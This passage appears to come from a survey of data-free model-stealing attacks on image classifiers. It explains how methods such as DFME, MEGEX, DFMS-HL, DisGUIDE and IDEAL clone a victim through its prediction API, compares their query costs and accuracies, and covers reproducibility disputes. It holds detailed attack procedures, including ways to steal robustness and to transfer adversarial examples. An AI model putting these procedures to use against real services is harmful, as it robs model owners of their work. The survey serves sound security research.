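The recovery depends on precise probabilities. If a service rounds 0.0004 down to zero, the logarithm is undefined. Rounding also interferes with forward differences, because a step of 0.001 changes the probabilities very little. When the service returns only the top label, the altered image nearly always gets the same label as the original. The measured slope then contains only the clone's share of the gradient, which DaST obtains without extra queries. Beetham and colleagues therefore say that methods of this kind work only with soft labels.

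### One direction or ten

More directions give a better gradient estimate but leave fewer queries for training the clone. Truong and colleagues measured how many queries DFME needed to reach 85% on CIFAR-10. It took 10.04 million with one direction, 10.02 million with three, 16.33 million with five, 13.80 million with eight and 20.00 million with ten. The counts don't rise steadily, so chance probably plays a part, but using few directions clearly didn't make the attack need more queries.

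This is surprising because the estimate is so far from the true gradient. With one direction, the estimate lies along a random line through the image, and the queries determine only which way it points along that line. Truong and colleagues tested whether this matters by randomly reversing the estimate half of the time, and the clone's accuracy never rose above 20%. A very weak signal is therefore enough as long as it points the right way. The errors probably largely cancel out, since each generator update combines 256 images, each with its own random direction, and 20 million queries allow more than 11,000 updates.

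MAZE's results with few directions were less favourable. Kariyappa and colleagues tried 1, 5, 10 and 20 directions at reduced query budgets. Fewer directions gave better clones on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, but accuracy peaked at five directions on GTSRB and at ten on CIFAR-10. They conclude that harder tasks need better gradients.

Truong and colleagues describe MAZE as unable to learn with one direction on CIFAR-10. The revised MAZE paper reports that using one direction lowers accuracy at 20 million queries but has little effect at 30 million. The remaining disagreement may come from the optimisers. Adam smooths out some of the noise by averaging the gradient over recent updates, whereas MAZE, according to the paper, trains its generator with plain stochastic gradient descent.

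Even with one direction, the number of queries is large. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) calls zeroth-order estimation costly and impractical for this reason. A paid service would charge for all 20 million queries. Truong and colleagues see a bigger threat to models that run on a user's own device, where queries are typically free and unlimited.

### Results that others could not repeat

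Truong and colleagues also tried to reproduce MAZE from its description. On CIFAR-10, their best clone reached 45.6% accuracy, about half of the 89.85% that Kariyappa and colleagues reported. On SVHN, it reached 91.1%, fairly close to the original 93.85%. They say in a footnote that Kariyappa and colleagues declined to share their code.

The two CIFAR-10 experiments used different victims, and the reproduction had 20 million queries compared with the original's 30 million. The smaller budget probably explains part of the gap, since 20 million queries were not enough to reach a normalised accuracy of 0.90 in MAZE's own results, but it is unlikely to explain a fall to 0.48. The reproduction may have failed because of settings that the paper does not specify or because of a problem with the original result, and the published figures are not enough to tell which. Kariyappa and colleagues have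 since released their code, and the revised paper links to it.

DFME's code was public from the start, but its CIFAR-10 result has also varied. Using that code and the same settings, Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021), in *MEGEX*, got an average of 80.6% over five runs, compared with the original 88.1%. Even this average is inflated, because they stopped and restarted any run whose clone was still below 40% after 10 million queries. An attacker without labelled test images could not recognise such a failure so easily, and would have paid for the queries. *MISLEADER* (2025), a paper on defences, reports 87.36% over five runs, much closer to the original, with a standard deviation of 0.78 points.

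That figure is for a ResNet-18 clone of a ResNet-34 victim, which belongs to the same family. Accuracy fell to 75.23% with a MobileNetV2 clone and 73.89% with a DenseNet-121 clone. The choice of clone architecture therefore matters more than Truong and colleagues suggested. They had argued that the attacker need not know the victim's architecture, only what kind of network suits the task, but all three clones are convolutional networks and meet that condition. The settings may suit ResNets best, but an attacker has no good way to find better ones without test data.

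On CIFAR-100, *MISLEADER* reports 58.72% accuracy for the ResNet-18 clone and under 29% for the other two clones, compared with 76.71% for the victim. Those attacks used 200 million queries, ten times the CIFAR-10 budget.

Truong and colleagues also acknowledge that their query budgets leave out the queries spent on tuning. Their preliminary experiments suggested that the attack can be sensitive to its settings, so an attacker starting from scratch would need more than 20 million queries, though how many more is unknown.

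### When the service supplies the gradient

Some services return an explanation with each prediction. A simple kind, called Vanilla Gradient, consists of the derivatives of the model's output with respect to every pixel, and shows users which parts of an image influenced the result. These derivatives are the victim's Jacobian, which the attacker would otherwise lack.

Miura and colleagues used this to build an attack called MEGEX. It follows DFME, except that the attacker puts the published derivatives into the chain rule to get the exact gradient for the generator. The attacker doesn't need to query altered copies of the images, so a round with one generator update and five clone updates takes six queries per image in the batch, compared with seven for DFME and sixteen for MAZE.

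The better gradient mattered more than the small saving per round. The table gives the clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_1$ loss, averaged over five runs.

| Queries | DFME, as rerun by Miura and colleagues | MEGEX |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33.6% | 72.1% |
| 10 million | 74.5% | 90.4% |
| 20 million | 80.6% | 92.3% |

With 10 million queries, MEGEX's clone was already more accurate than the one Truong and colleagues obtained with 30 million. The final gap between the columns is nearly twelve points, much more than the 3.8% that MAZE lost by estimating gradients. MAZE used ten directions per image, while this rerun of DFME used one. The rerun also fell short of DFME's published 88.1%, which MEGEX exceeds by only about four points. Poor gradients thus reduce accuracy more than MAZE's test suggests when queries are scarce, though how much more is uncertain.

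With the KL divergence, exact gradients made no difference on CIFAR-10, and both attacks ended at 72.1% accuracy. Miura and colleagues attribute this to vanishing gradients, since a gradient can have the right direction and still be too small to train the generator well. The result is good evidence that the KL divergence, not noise in the gradient estimates, limited the accuracy of DFME's weaker variant. On SVHN, the two attacks performed equally well with either loss. With the $\ell_1$ loss, both had reached about 92% after half a million queries, so there was little room for improvement.

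MEGEX needs the service to return the raw derivatives for all ten classes, or 30,720 numbers for each CIFAR-10 image, but an explanation meant for people might cover only the predicted class. Many services would also choose a more refined method, such as SmoothGrad, which reduces the noise in the map of derivatives, or Integrated Gradients, which corrects for important pixels whose own derivative is small. Neither method returns the victim's exact gradient. Miura and colleagues did not test the attack with either one and leave open whether it would still work.

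## 2021–2024: Attacks that see only the top label

A service can stop gradient estimation by returning only the top label, which Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues (2024) call a trivial defence in *CaBaGE*. Some services do this anyway. Wang (2021), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model*, gives Clarifai's image classifier and the voice assistants Siri and Cortana as examples. Anyone attacking such a service has to train both the clone and the generator from hard labels.

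### Why the estimated gradient vanishes

Suppose a victim model classifies one-pixel images as "cat" or "dog", and gives "cat" the probability $\sigma(2x)$ for a pixel value $x$ between −1 and 1. The probability is 0.80218 at $x = 0.7$ and 0.80250 at $x = 0.701$, so the measured slope is 0.00032/0.001 = 0.32, which matches the true derivative. If the service returns only the top label, it returns "cat" both times and the measured slope is zero.

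The label changes only if the step crosses the decision boundary at $x = 0$, which happens for one pixel value in 2,000. When it does, the measured slope is 1/0.001 = 1,000, while the derivative of the probability there is 0.5. The estimate is nearly always zero and occasionally far too large. More queries don't help, because the label is constant, with zero derivative, on each side of the boundary. A larger step crosses the boundary more often but no longer measures a local slope.

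### Soft labels rebuilt from distances

Hard labels are informative close to a decision boundary, where a small step changes the label about half the time. Wang's method, ZSDB3KD, uses this to rebuild soft labels. An image close to the boundary with "dog" probably resembles a dog, so its distance from each class's boundary can replace the missing probabilities.

To measure the distance from a cat image to "dog", the method draws a line from it to an image that the victim labels "dog" and finds the point $\bar x$ where the label changes, by repeatedly halving the interval. It then looks for a closer point on the same boundary. For this it takes small steps from $\bar x$ in $Q$ random directions $u_q$ and computes

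$$\hat g = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} s_q u_q$$

where $s_q$ is 1 if the victim answers "dog" after the step and −1 otherwise. The average $\hat g$ points roughly straight across the boundary. The method moves $\bar x$ a little in that direction, searches again along the line back to the cat image, and repeats this until the distance stops shrinking.

If $r_i$ is the distance to class $i$ and $S$ is the sum of $1/r_i$ over all classes except the image's own, the rebuilt logits are

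$$a_{\text{own}} = \frac{1}{S}, \qquad a_i = \frac{1/r_i}{S^2}$$

For a cat image at distance 1 from "dog" and 4 from "lorry", $S$ is 1.25 and the logits for cat, dog and lorry are 0.80, 0.64 and 0.16. A softmax at Wang's temperature of 0.3 turns these into probabilities of about 0.59, 0.34 and 0.07.

These rebuilt labels work well on real images. A student trained on CIFAR-10 with them reached 78.30% accuracy, compared with 77.81% using the teacher's actual soft labels and 77.28% using only the true labels. The 78.30% is the best of several runs with different numbers of queries, so it is weak evidence that the rebuilt labels are better than the teacher's, but they evidently work about as well.

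Without real images, the method starts from noise and pushes each image away from its nearest boundary. Wang reasons that training separates the classes as widely as possible, so training images should lie farther from the boundaries than noise does. The method therefore applies the confidence rule using distance instead of probability. The student reached 96.54% accuracy on MNIST and 59.46% on CIFAR-10, where the teacher reached 79.30%. Without flipped, shifted and rotated copies of the images, the student's CIFAR-10 accuracy was 37.58%.

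Sanyal and colleagues say the method uses 4 billion queries. Wang gives no total, but the settings make that figure plausible. Searching once for each of 80,000 images, at up to 5,000 queries per search, takes up to 400 million queries, and the method searches again after every push, up to 100 times per image.

### DFMS-HL: an image prior and a class-balance loss

Sanyal and colleagues' attack, DFMS-HL, needs 8 million queries. It trains the clone on the victim's hard labels with ordinary cross-entropy and trains the generator without the victim. It does not try to recover soft labels or the victim's gradient.

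The generator's loss has two terms. An adversarial loss, as in an ordinary generative adversarial network, rewards images that a discriminator $D$ cannot distinguish from a set of proxy images. The other term is DAFL's class-balance loss, computed on the clone in the way that DaST substituted the clone for the victim:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar c_k \log \bar c_k$$

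Here $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $x$ is a proxy image, $\bar c$ is the clone's average output over the batch, and $\lambda$ is 500 for CIFAR-10. An untrained clone would be useless for measuring class balance, so the attack prepares one:

1. Train a generator and discriminator on the proxy images alone.
2. Label a mixture of proxy and generated images with 50,000 queries and train a first clone.
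3. Train the generator further on both losses, using the first clone to measure balance.
4. Train a new clone from scratch on the improved images, with another 50,000 queries.
5. Alternate single updates of the generator and the clone until the query budget runs out.

Only the clone's training uses queries, whereas MAZE spent most of its queries on the generator.

The proxy images can be photographs or drawings. To make the drawings, Sanyal and colleagues placed triangles, rectangles, circles and ellipses at random on a plain background, then blurred the image, shrank it to the size of a CIFAR-10 image and converted it to grey. Against a victim with about 94% accuracy, the clone reached 85.92% when they used both large and small shapes, compared with 80.34% for large shapes only and 56.30% for small shapes only. ZSDB3KD reached 50.18% on a comparable victim.

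The next table gives the clone's accuracy for a CIFAR-10 victim with 95.59% accuracy. The last column is for DFMS-SL, a soft-label variant that trains the clone with DFME's $\ell_1$ loss and had 20 million queries.

| Proxy images | DFMS-HL (hard labels) | DFMS-SL (soft labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn shapes | 84.51% | 91.24% |
| SVHN | 84.83% | not tested |
| Ten CIFAR-100 classes | 85.53% | 90.88% |
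| 40 CIFAR-100 classes | 92.06% | 93.96% |

The hard-label clone is less than four points behind DFME's published 88.1% with drawings, and ahead of it with 40 classes of photographs. DFME used soft labels and 20 million queries. The difference between the two columns overstates the value of soft labels, because the soft-label variant also had two and a half times as many queries.

On CIFAR-100, where the victim's accuracy was 78.52%, 10 million queries brought the clone to 72.83% with CIFAR-10 as the proxy set but only 43.56% with drawings. Drawings were nearly sufficient for ten classes but worked poorly for a hundred.

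Both terms of the generator's loss improve the clone's accuracy. When Sanyal and colleagues stopped updating the discriminator in tests with smaller networks, the images degenerated and accuracy fell from 67.03% to 57.06%. Leaving out the class-balance loss lowered accuracy by about six points and left some classes with few images. Balance probably matters more with hard labels than with soft ones, because a hard label gives no information about the other classes. Accuracy varied little with the weight of the balance term, staying between 69.1% and 69.7% for values of $\lambda$ from 100 to 1,000.

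### Whether proxy images count as data

The DFMS-HL paper calls its attack data-free in its title, but Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023) that using any proxy set, even one made of random shapes, breaks the data-free setting.

"Data-free" has two meanings in the literature, according to *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers design and evaluate model-stealing attacks. In the strict sense, the attacker uses no real data at any stage. In the looser sense, no real data is used to train the clone, though some may have been used to train the generator. Oliynyk and colleagues adopt the looser sense, partly because many attacks rely on published image generators that somebody else trained on real photographs. They concede that an attacker who needs photographs for the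 generator needs the same data as one who sends the photographs directly to the victim model.

This requirement is what matters to an attacker. The objection to the drawings is weak because anyone can draw 50,000 pictures of shapes, so 84.51% can fairly be called a data-free result. The 92.06% cannot, since DFMS-HL even sends proxy images to the victim in its second step, although it later discards the clone trained on them. The 92.06% should therefore be compared with KnockoffNets rather than with DFME.

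The 40 classes are also more closely related to CIFAR-10 than Sanyal and colleagues suggest. They include furniture, flowers and trees, and none overlaps with CIFAR-10's classes, but the photographs come from the same parent collection. SVHN's photographs of house numbers, a quite different subject, gave almost the same accuracy as the drawings. Real proxy images seem to help only if they resemble the victim's data or are varied enough.

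The SVHN result nevertheless shows that a generator helps. When Truong and colleagues queried a similar victim directly with SVHN images, their clone reached only 66.6%, even though they had soft labels. DFMS-HL also started from SVHN images and reached 84.83% with hard labels, but it used 160 times as many queries.

### What remains of the two rules

Under the disagreement rule, an attacker who sees only the victim's top label $y$ can still compute the cross-entropy $-\log C_y(x)$, which measures how far the clone $C$ is from that answer. But the derivative of $y$ is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient comes only from the clone, as in DaST. A generator that follows this gradient lowers the clone's probability for $y$, whether or not the victim is close to changing its answer too. It therefore searches for images on which the clone is unsure or wrong, and each update requires a query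 to learn $y$. DFMS-HL omits the disagreement term, whereas Beetham and colleagues keep it with the help of their second clone.

When the attacker sees only the top label, choosing queries by confidence is easier than choosing them by disagreement. DFMS-HL has no explicit confidence term, but other hard-label attacks follow DaST in training the generator on the clone's confidence in a chosen class.

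Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, object that such images teach the clone little. If the clone is already sure of an image, the victim will probably agree, and the reply confirms what the clone has learned. DAFL's critics had made a similar complaint about images that ignore the student, but here the problem is worse, since the loss actively seeks images that the clone finds easy. Pei and colleagues keep the confidence term and add a penalty on the variance of the clone's probabilities across the classes:

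$$\mathrm{Var}(C(x)) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(C_k(x) - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^2$$

The variance is zero when all classes are equally probable, so the penalty moves images towards the clone's decision boundaries, where the victim's label is more likely to differ from the clone's. The penalty alone would gather the images where all the classes meet, so another term pushes images of the same class apart.

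### High-entropy examples and the theft of robustness

Yuan and colleagues also query near the clone's boundaries, but their goal is to copy a victim's robustness, meaning its resistance to adversarial examples. Owners usually make a model robust by adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. This takes far more computation than ordinary training, so a robust model is a more valuable target.

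An attacker could collect labels from the victim and then apply adversarial training to the clone, but this works badly. Yuan and colleagues instead send the victim high-entropy examples, images altered until the clone is as undecided as possible. Starting from a synthetic image, they repeat the step

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x H(C(x))\big)$$

ten times with $\alpha = 0.03$, where $H$ is the entropy of the clone's output. The victim's answers show on which side of its own boundary each image lies. A clone that learns these answers should place its boundaries where the victim's are, and the distance from an image to the nearest boundary determines how easily a small alteration changes its class.

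Their attack runs for 300 epochs of two stages each:

1. Draw 256 noise vectors and a random class for each. Adjust the vectors and the generator for ten steps so that the clone assigns each image to its class, with a class-balance term weighted by 3. Store the images.
2. Draw a batch of stored images, distort them at random, turn them into high-entropy examples, query the victim on these and update the clone. Do this 500 times.

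The attack uses the confidence rule to make images in the first stage, then reverses the rule in the second stage before querying. Only the second stage uses queries, $300 \times 256 \times 500 = 38.4$ million in total. The attack stores the images from the first stage, and every high-entropy example made from them needs a new query. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, instead describes the attack as reusing high-entropy examples to reduce costs.

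The victim for CIFAR-10 was an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Robust accuracy in the table is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, has changed each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. All the clones learned from synthetic images.

| Model | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 82.57% | 47.91% |
| Clone, adversarial training | 36.15% | 11.43% |
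| Clone, queries with adversarial examples | 67.78% | 27.89% |
| Clone, queries with uncertain examples | 74.24% | 34.41% |
| Clone, queries with high-entropy examples | 77.86% | 39.51% |

On CIFAR-100, the clone reached 51.94% accuracy and 19.30% robust accuracy, against the victim's 56.76% and 26.84%. With half the queries, the clone still reached 74% to 76% accuracy and about 35% to 36% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Removing the class-balance term lowered the score by only about one point, much less than in DFMS-HL, probably because choosing classes at random already balances the batch.

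When Yuan and colleagues used a stronger method to make the victim robust, the victim's robust accuracy rose to 52.19%, but the clone's fell to 37.73%.

The clone also helps an attacker make adversarial examples that fool the victim. With one common attack and the same limit on pixel changes, 24.59% of the examples made with the clone fooled the hardened victim, compared with 14.52% of those made with a DFMS-HL clone and 31.25% of those made with the victim's own gradients.

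Uncertain examples, the nearest rival in the table, come from an earlier attack that needed proxy data. They aim for equal probability on every class and limit how far each pixel may move. Yuan and colleagues argue that this target is too rigid and gathers the images at the point where all classes meet, while high-entropy examples spread along the boundaries. The formula in their paper does not support the distinction. It measures the distance to the uniform distribution $u$ by

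$$\mathrm{KL}(C(x)\,\|\,u) = \ln K - H(C(x))$$

so reducing it is the same as raising the entropy. Yet their two-dimensional illustration, which has no limit on movement, does show the two kinds of examples ending up in different places. Perhaps their code computes the divergence in the opposite order, which heavily penalises any class with a probability near zero. The limit on pixel changes seems to matter more for robustness in any case. In a test with proxy images, restoring it lowered robust accuracy by 3.1 points, while switching to the other objective lowered it by 0.7.

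### Class balance on its own

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity*, went further than DFMS-HL by training the generator without a discriminator or proxy images, using only the class-balance loss, again computed on the clone. The clone in their attack, DB-DFMS, learns from the victim's probabilities through the $\ell_1$ loss on recovered logits, so this is not a hard-label attack. But the generator needs nothing from the victim, so it could be trained the same way with hard labels, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

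The clone reached 88.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, using 20 million queries to a victim with 93.0% accuracy. In the same tests, DFME reached 86.9% and DFMS-SL 89.6%, though DFMS-SL took almost three times as long to train. The clone's fidelity was 92.1%, higher than its accuracy, so it copied some of the victim's mistakes.

Liu and colleagues conclude that diversity across classes is the key to a good set of queries. They measured it as the entropy of the victim's predictions, which can be at most 2.30 nats for ten classes:

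| Queries | Entropy | Clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 1.05 | 18.4% |
| SVHN | 1.10 | 36.9% |
| Random noise | 1.20 | 32.8% |
| DB-DFMS | 1.95 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.16 | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.30 | 92.5% |

The faces did worse than noise, so realism is not enough. But six sets of queries are too few to establish that entropy is the cause, and DFME is a counterexample, since its images produce a good clone despite their comparatively low entropy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that difficult images can make up for a lack of diversity.

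When Liu and colleagues replaced the clone's $\ell_1$ loss with the KL divergence, its accuracy fell from 88.5% to 75.8%, a slightly larger drop than in DFME. The generator in DB-DFMS never uses that loss, so fading gradients at the generator cannot explain the drop. In DFME too, much of the gain from the $\ell_1$ loss may therefore have come from the clone's training.

It is less clear why the balance loss works without a confidence term, since ambiguous images can satisfy it and it had barely helped DAFL's generator on its own. Ambiguity may not be a drawback here. Liu and colleagues also tried maximising the entropy of each image separately, which rewards images that the clone cannot classify, and report good results, though slightly worse than with the original version.

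They also report good results for a version whose loss counts only the clone's top labels. As written, that loss has zero gradient almost everywhere, just as a hard-label victim does, so the generator should hardly learn. Unless they used an approximation that the paper does not mention, much of the attack's success may come from the generator's architecture. Without convolutional layers, the generator did no better than random noise. An untrained convolutional generator would have been a useful control, but their baseline was independent noise in every pixel.

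## 2022–2025: Disagreement between two clones, and smaller query budgets

An attacker can measure confidence and class balance on a single clone, but measuring disagreement takes two models. Earlier attacks compared the clone with the victim. Two later attacks compare two clones instead: Dual Student, by Beetham and colleagues, and the closely related *DisGUIDE*, by Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues (2023). The attacker owns both clones and can therefore compute the generator's gradient exactly, without querying the victim. The attacker can also train the generator the same way whether the victim returns soft or hard labels.

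### Why disagreement between clones is informative

The two clones have the same architecture and learn from the same images and replies, but they start from different random weights. They therefore tend to differ on images about which the replies so far have taught them little. A round has three steps:

1. Generate images, run them through both clones and update the generator to increase the difference between their outputs.
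2. Generate new images and query the victim once on each.
3. Update each clone separately to match the replies.

One set of replies trains both clones, so the second clone costs computing time but no queries.

Beetham and colleagues justify the method with the triangle inequality. For victim $V$, clones $C_1$ and $C_2$, and any of the usual distances,

$$\|C_1(x) - C_2(x)\| \;\le\; \|C_1(x) - V(x)\| + \|C_2(x) - V(x)\|$$

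If the clones are a distance $D$ apart, their distances from the victim add up to at least $D$, so at least one of them is $D/2$ or more from the victim. For example, if the clones output the probabilities (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), their $\ell_1$ distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so at least one is 0.3 or more from the victim, whatever the victim's output is. If the victim outputs (0.55, 0.45), both clones are off by exactly 0.3. If it outputs (0.9, 0.1), they are off by 0.4 and 1.0. Similarly, if the clones' top labels differ, at most one can match the victim's.

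### Inputs on which both clones are wrong

The inequality gives no upper limit on the clones' errors. If both clones output (0.7, 0.3) and the victim outputs (0.1, 0.9), each clone's output is 1.2 from the victim's, but the clones agree, so the generator gets no reward for the image.

Both clones can move closer to the victim as their disagreement increases, although Beetham and colleagues write that increasing it ensures that one of them moves away. Suppose the generator switches from the image on which both clones are wrong to the earlier one, where the victim's output was (0.55, 0.45). The disagreement rises from 0 to 0.6, but each clone's distance from the victim falls from 1.2 to 0.3. The bound guarantees that the images the generator finds are useful, but not that it finds the worst errors.

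Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the clones could agree completely on wrong predictions. They say this did not happen in their experiments, and suggest retraining from new random weights if it does. Shared errors are plausible because the clones have the same architecture and were trained on the same data. Clones with different architectures might share fewer errors, but the main tests of both attacks used two ResNet-18 clones.

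Active learning, the study of how to choose the examples most worth labelling, has long used a similar strategy called query by committee. The strategy trains several models on the examples labelled so far, then requests a label for the example on which they disagree most. It usually selects from a fixed pool of real examples, whereas the generator makes new ones. As with the two clones, disagreement within the committee does not reveal errors that all the models share.

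Disagreement between models also differs from the uncertainty of one model. Suppose the victim outputs (0.5, 0.5) for an image. Once both clones have learned this output, they agree, and the generator is no longer rewarded for making the image. A rule that selects images for which a single clone has high uncertainty, like the one in the high-entropy attack, would keep choosing it.

### The two generator losses

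Dual Student's generator minimises the negative of the $\ell_1$ distance between the clones' outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\|C_1(x) - C_2(x)\|_1$$

DisGUIDE uses the standard deviation across the clones, averaged over the $N$ images in the batch and the $K$ classes, and adds the class-balance loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{sd}\big(C_{1,k}(x^i),\, C_{2,k}(x^i)\big) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar c_k \log \bar c_k$$

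Here $\bar c$ is the average output of both clones over the batch, and $\lambda$ is 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for CIFAR-100. The standard deviation of two numbers is proportional to the distance between them, so with two clones the first term is a multiple of the $\ell_1$ distance. An advantage of the standard deviation is that it also works for three or more clones.

The attacks therefore reward the same kind of disagreement and differ mainly in their other components. Besides the class-balance loss, DisGUIDE uses experience replay, as MAZE does, and stores up to a million images and replies. It also converts one in eight generated images to greyscale, because Sanyal and colleagues had found that greyscale images covered the classes better. With hard labels, this conversion raised DisGUIDE's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.54% to 87.93%, but results varied enough between runs that the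 gain is uncertain.

The clones need enough updates to keep up with the generator. Dual Student's clone reached 91.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with five clone updates for each generator update, but only 66.59% with one and 76.05% with ten. For each generator update, DisGUIDE updates the clones once on new images and then three times on stored images, for a total of four.

### Results with millions of queries

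The table gives the clones' accuracy and, in brackets, the number of queries in millions. The figures for DFME, the gradient-estimating attack, come from Beetham and colleagues. The victims' accuracy was about 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on CIFAR-100.

| Dataset and labels | DFME | Dual Student | DisGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, soft | 88.10% (20) | 91.34% (20) | 94.02% (20) |
| CIFAR-10, hard | 68.40% (20) | 78.72% (20) | 87.93% (8) |
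| CIFAR-100, soft | 26.46% (20) | 45.32% (20) | 69.47% (10) |
| CIFAR-100, hard | 6.91% (20) | 9.77% (20) | 62.04% (10) |

Both two-clone attacks beat DFME in every row, and DisGUIDE's soft-label clone on CIFAR-10 comes within two percentage points of the victim's accuracy. DisGUIDE's figures are the accuracy of both clones' combined predictions at the end of the attack, averaged over five runs. An attacker who wants just one model loses little accuracy by keeping a single clone, which averaged 93.95% on CIFAR-10 with soft labels and 60.55% on CIFAR-100 with hard labels.

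DisGUIDE worked with hard labels on CIFAR-100, where Dual Student failed. Its victim in that test was a ResNet-18, the same architecture as its clones, but it still reached 58.72% accuracy against a ResNet-34, which Dual Student also attacked. That is six times Dual Student's accuracy with half the queries. Beetham and colleagues attribute Dual Student's failure to the lack of a class-balance term. Their generator searches for confusing images, but nothing spreads those images across the hundred classes, and some classes remained rare in several runs. The lack of replay may also have hurt their attack, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of class balance. It is consistent with the distillation results, where disagreement alone worked with ten classes but fell behind with a hundred.

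DisGUIDE's 62.04% is above the 43.56% that DFMS-HL had reached with drawn shapes but below the 72.83% it had reached with CIFAR-10 photographs, so stealing a hundred-class model still worked best with suitable photographs.

On the simpler datasets, where Beetham and colleagues allowed 2 million queries, the second clone helped most with hard labels. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy rose from 48.91% with DFME to 80.53% with two clones. On SVHN, where DFME already reached 93.87%, it rose to 95.43%.

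Disagreement can also improve a clone made by another attack. Beetham and colleagues took a finished DFMS-HL clone, added a second clone and a generator, both with random initial weights, and continued training for a million queries. The CIFAR-10 clone's accuracy rose from 79.61% to 85.06%. They attribute the gain to the disagreement term, which DFMS-HL lacks. On CIFAR-100, the extra training added less than one percentage point.

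Dual Student needs fewer queries than DFME partly because its generator uses none. DFME uses seven queries for each image in a batch, two for the generator and five for the clone, while Dual Student uses only the five. DFME needed 11.56 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so dropping the generator's queries alone would reduce that to about 8.3 million. Dual Student needed 6.43 million, which suggests that its images were also more useful. DisGUIDE matched DFME's final accuracy of 88.10% after an average of 3.13 million queries.

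Beetham and colleagues attribute the better images to better gradients. They compared the two-clone gradient and DFME's estimate with the true gradient, which the attacker would get by differentiating through the victim. The two-clone gradient was closer on both generated and real images. DFME's estimate is easy to beat, however, since an estimate from one random direction is almost perpendicular to the true gradient.

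The clones were also useful for making adversarial examples to fool the victim. Beetham and colleagues made these with projected gradient descent, which changes the pixels in many small steps, and allowed changes of up to 3/255 of the pixel range. The CIFAR-10 victim misclassified 91.04% of the examples made with Dual Student's soft-label clone, compared with 83.59% for DFME's clone and 55.01% for a network trained on the victim's own training data. With the victim's own gradients, the rate was 96.78%. Beetham and colleagues explain that millions of queries bring a clone's gradients close to the victim's, while training on the same photographs does not. The rate for Dual Student's hard-label clone was 62.21%, below the 72.40% for a DFMS-HL clone.

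### IDEAL: confidence with 250,000 queries

Rosenthal and colleagues estimate that 20 million queries could cost up to $100,000, or half a cent each. At that price even DisGUIDE's 8 million hard-label queries would cost $40,000, which may be more than the model is worth to a thief. Zhang and colleagues had already aimed for much smaller budgets in 2022 with IDEAL, which uses one clone, hard labels and the confidence rule. Each round has three steps:

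1. Give the generator new random weights. Draw a batch of noise vectors and a random target class for each.
2. Train the generator for five steps with the clone's weights fixed. The loss is the cross-entropy between the clone's output and the target class, plus five times the class-balance loss, also computed on the clone.
3. Generate a batch of images, ask the victim for the top label of each, and train the clone on the replies.

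With batches of 250 images, a budget of 250,000 queries allows 1,000 rounds. The generator never queries the victim, so every query yields a training image.

Restarting the generator each round, like limiting it to a small number of steps, keeps it from exploiting the clone's mistakes, since it cannot build on images that suited an earlier clone. On CIFAR-10, keeping the generator's weights between rounds lowered the clone's accuracy from 68.82% to 55.32%. Without the class-balance loss, accuracy was 62.68%, and without the confidence term it was 10.68%, about chance level.

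The last result seems to conflict with DB-DFMS, which trained its generator with only a class-balance loss and still produced a good clone. But DB-DFMS used soft labels and 80 times as many queries, and it never reset its generator's weights. Five training steps from random weights may not be enough for a generator to learn to produce useful images from the balance loss alone.

Zhang and colleagues report 96.32% accuracy on MNIST with 25,000 queries and 87.65% on SVHN with 100,000. With 2 million queries, the clone reached 36.96% on CIFAR-100 and 27.95% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They also attacked a digit classifier on Microsoft Azure and got over 98% accuracy with 10,000 queries, compared with DaST's 20 million. This was probably a different model from the one Zhou and colleagues had attacked, because that model's own accuracy was only 91.93%.

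### What IDEAL's code counts as a query

While testing a new attack, CaBaGE, Rosenthal and colleagues later found that IDEAL's published code sends the victim more queries than the IDEAL paper counts. The code randomly alters each synthetic image before every query, but counts all the altered versions of an image as one query. For most datasets the only alteration is a mirror image, so each image can produce two different queries. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the code also shifts the image by up to four pixels in each direction. With nine vertical positions, nine horizontal ones and the mirror image, each image has $9 \times 9 \times 2 = 162$ possible versions.

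An image can have at most 162 different versions, and the number the code sends depends on how often it reuses each image. The CIFAR-10 budget of 250,000 could still mean up to 40 million different queries. The MNIST results are less doubtful, since even double the budget of 25,000 is small.

Rosenthal and colleagues reran IDEAL without the alterations, so that it kept to its stated budget. The table compares IDEAL's published results with those from the rerun, and with the results of DisGUIDE and CaBaGE. All the attacks used hard labels.

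| Victim | Queries | IDEAL, published | IDEAL, rerun | DisGUIDE | CaBaGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (LeNet) | 25,000 | 96.32% | 86.40% | 91.23% | 94.49% |
| SVHN (ResNet-18) | 100,000 | 87.65% | 72.60% | 75.83% | 78.09% |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-34) | 250,000 | 68.82% | 20.40% | 18.05% | 26.03% |
| CIFAR-100 (ResNet-34) | 2 million | 36.96% | 7.94% | 32.65% | 43.75% |
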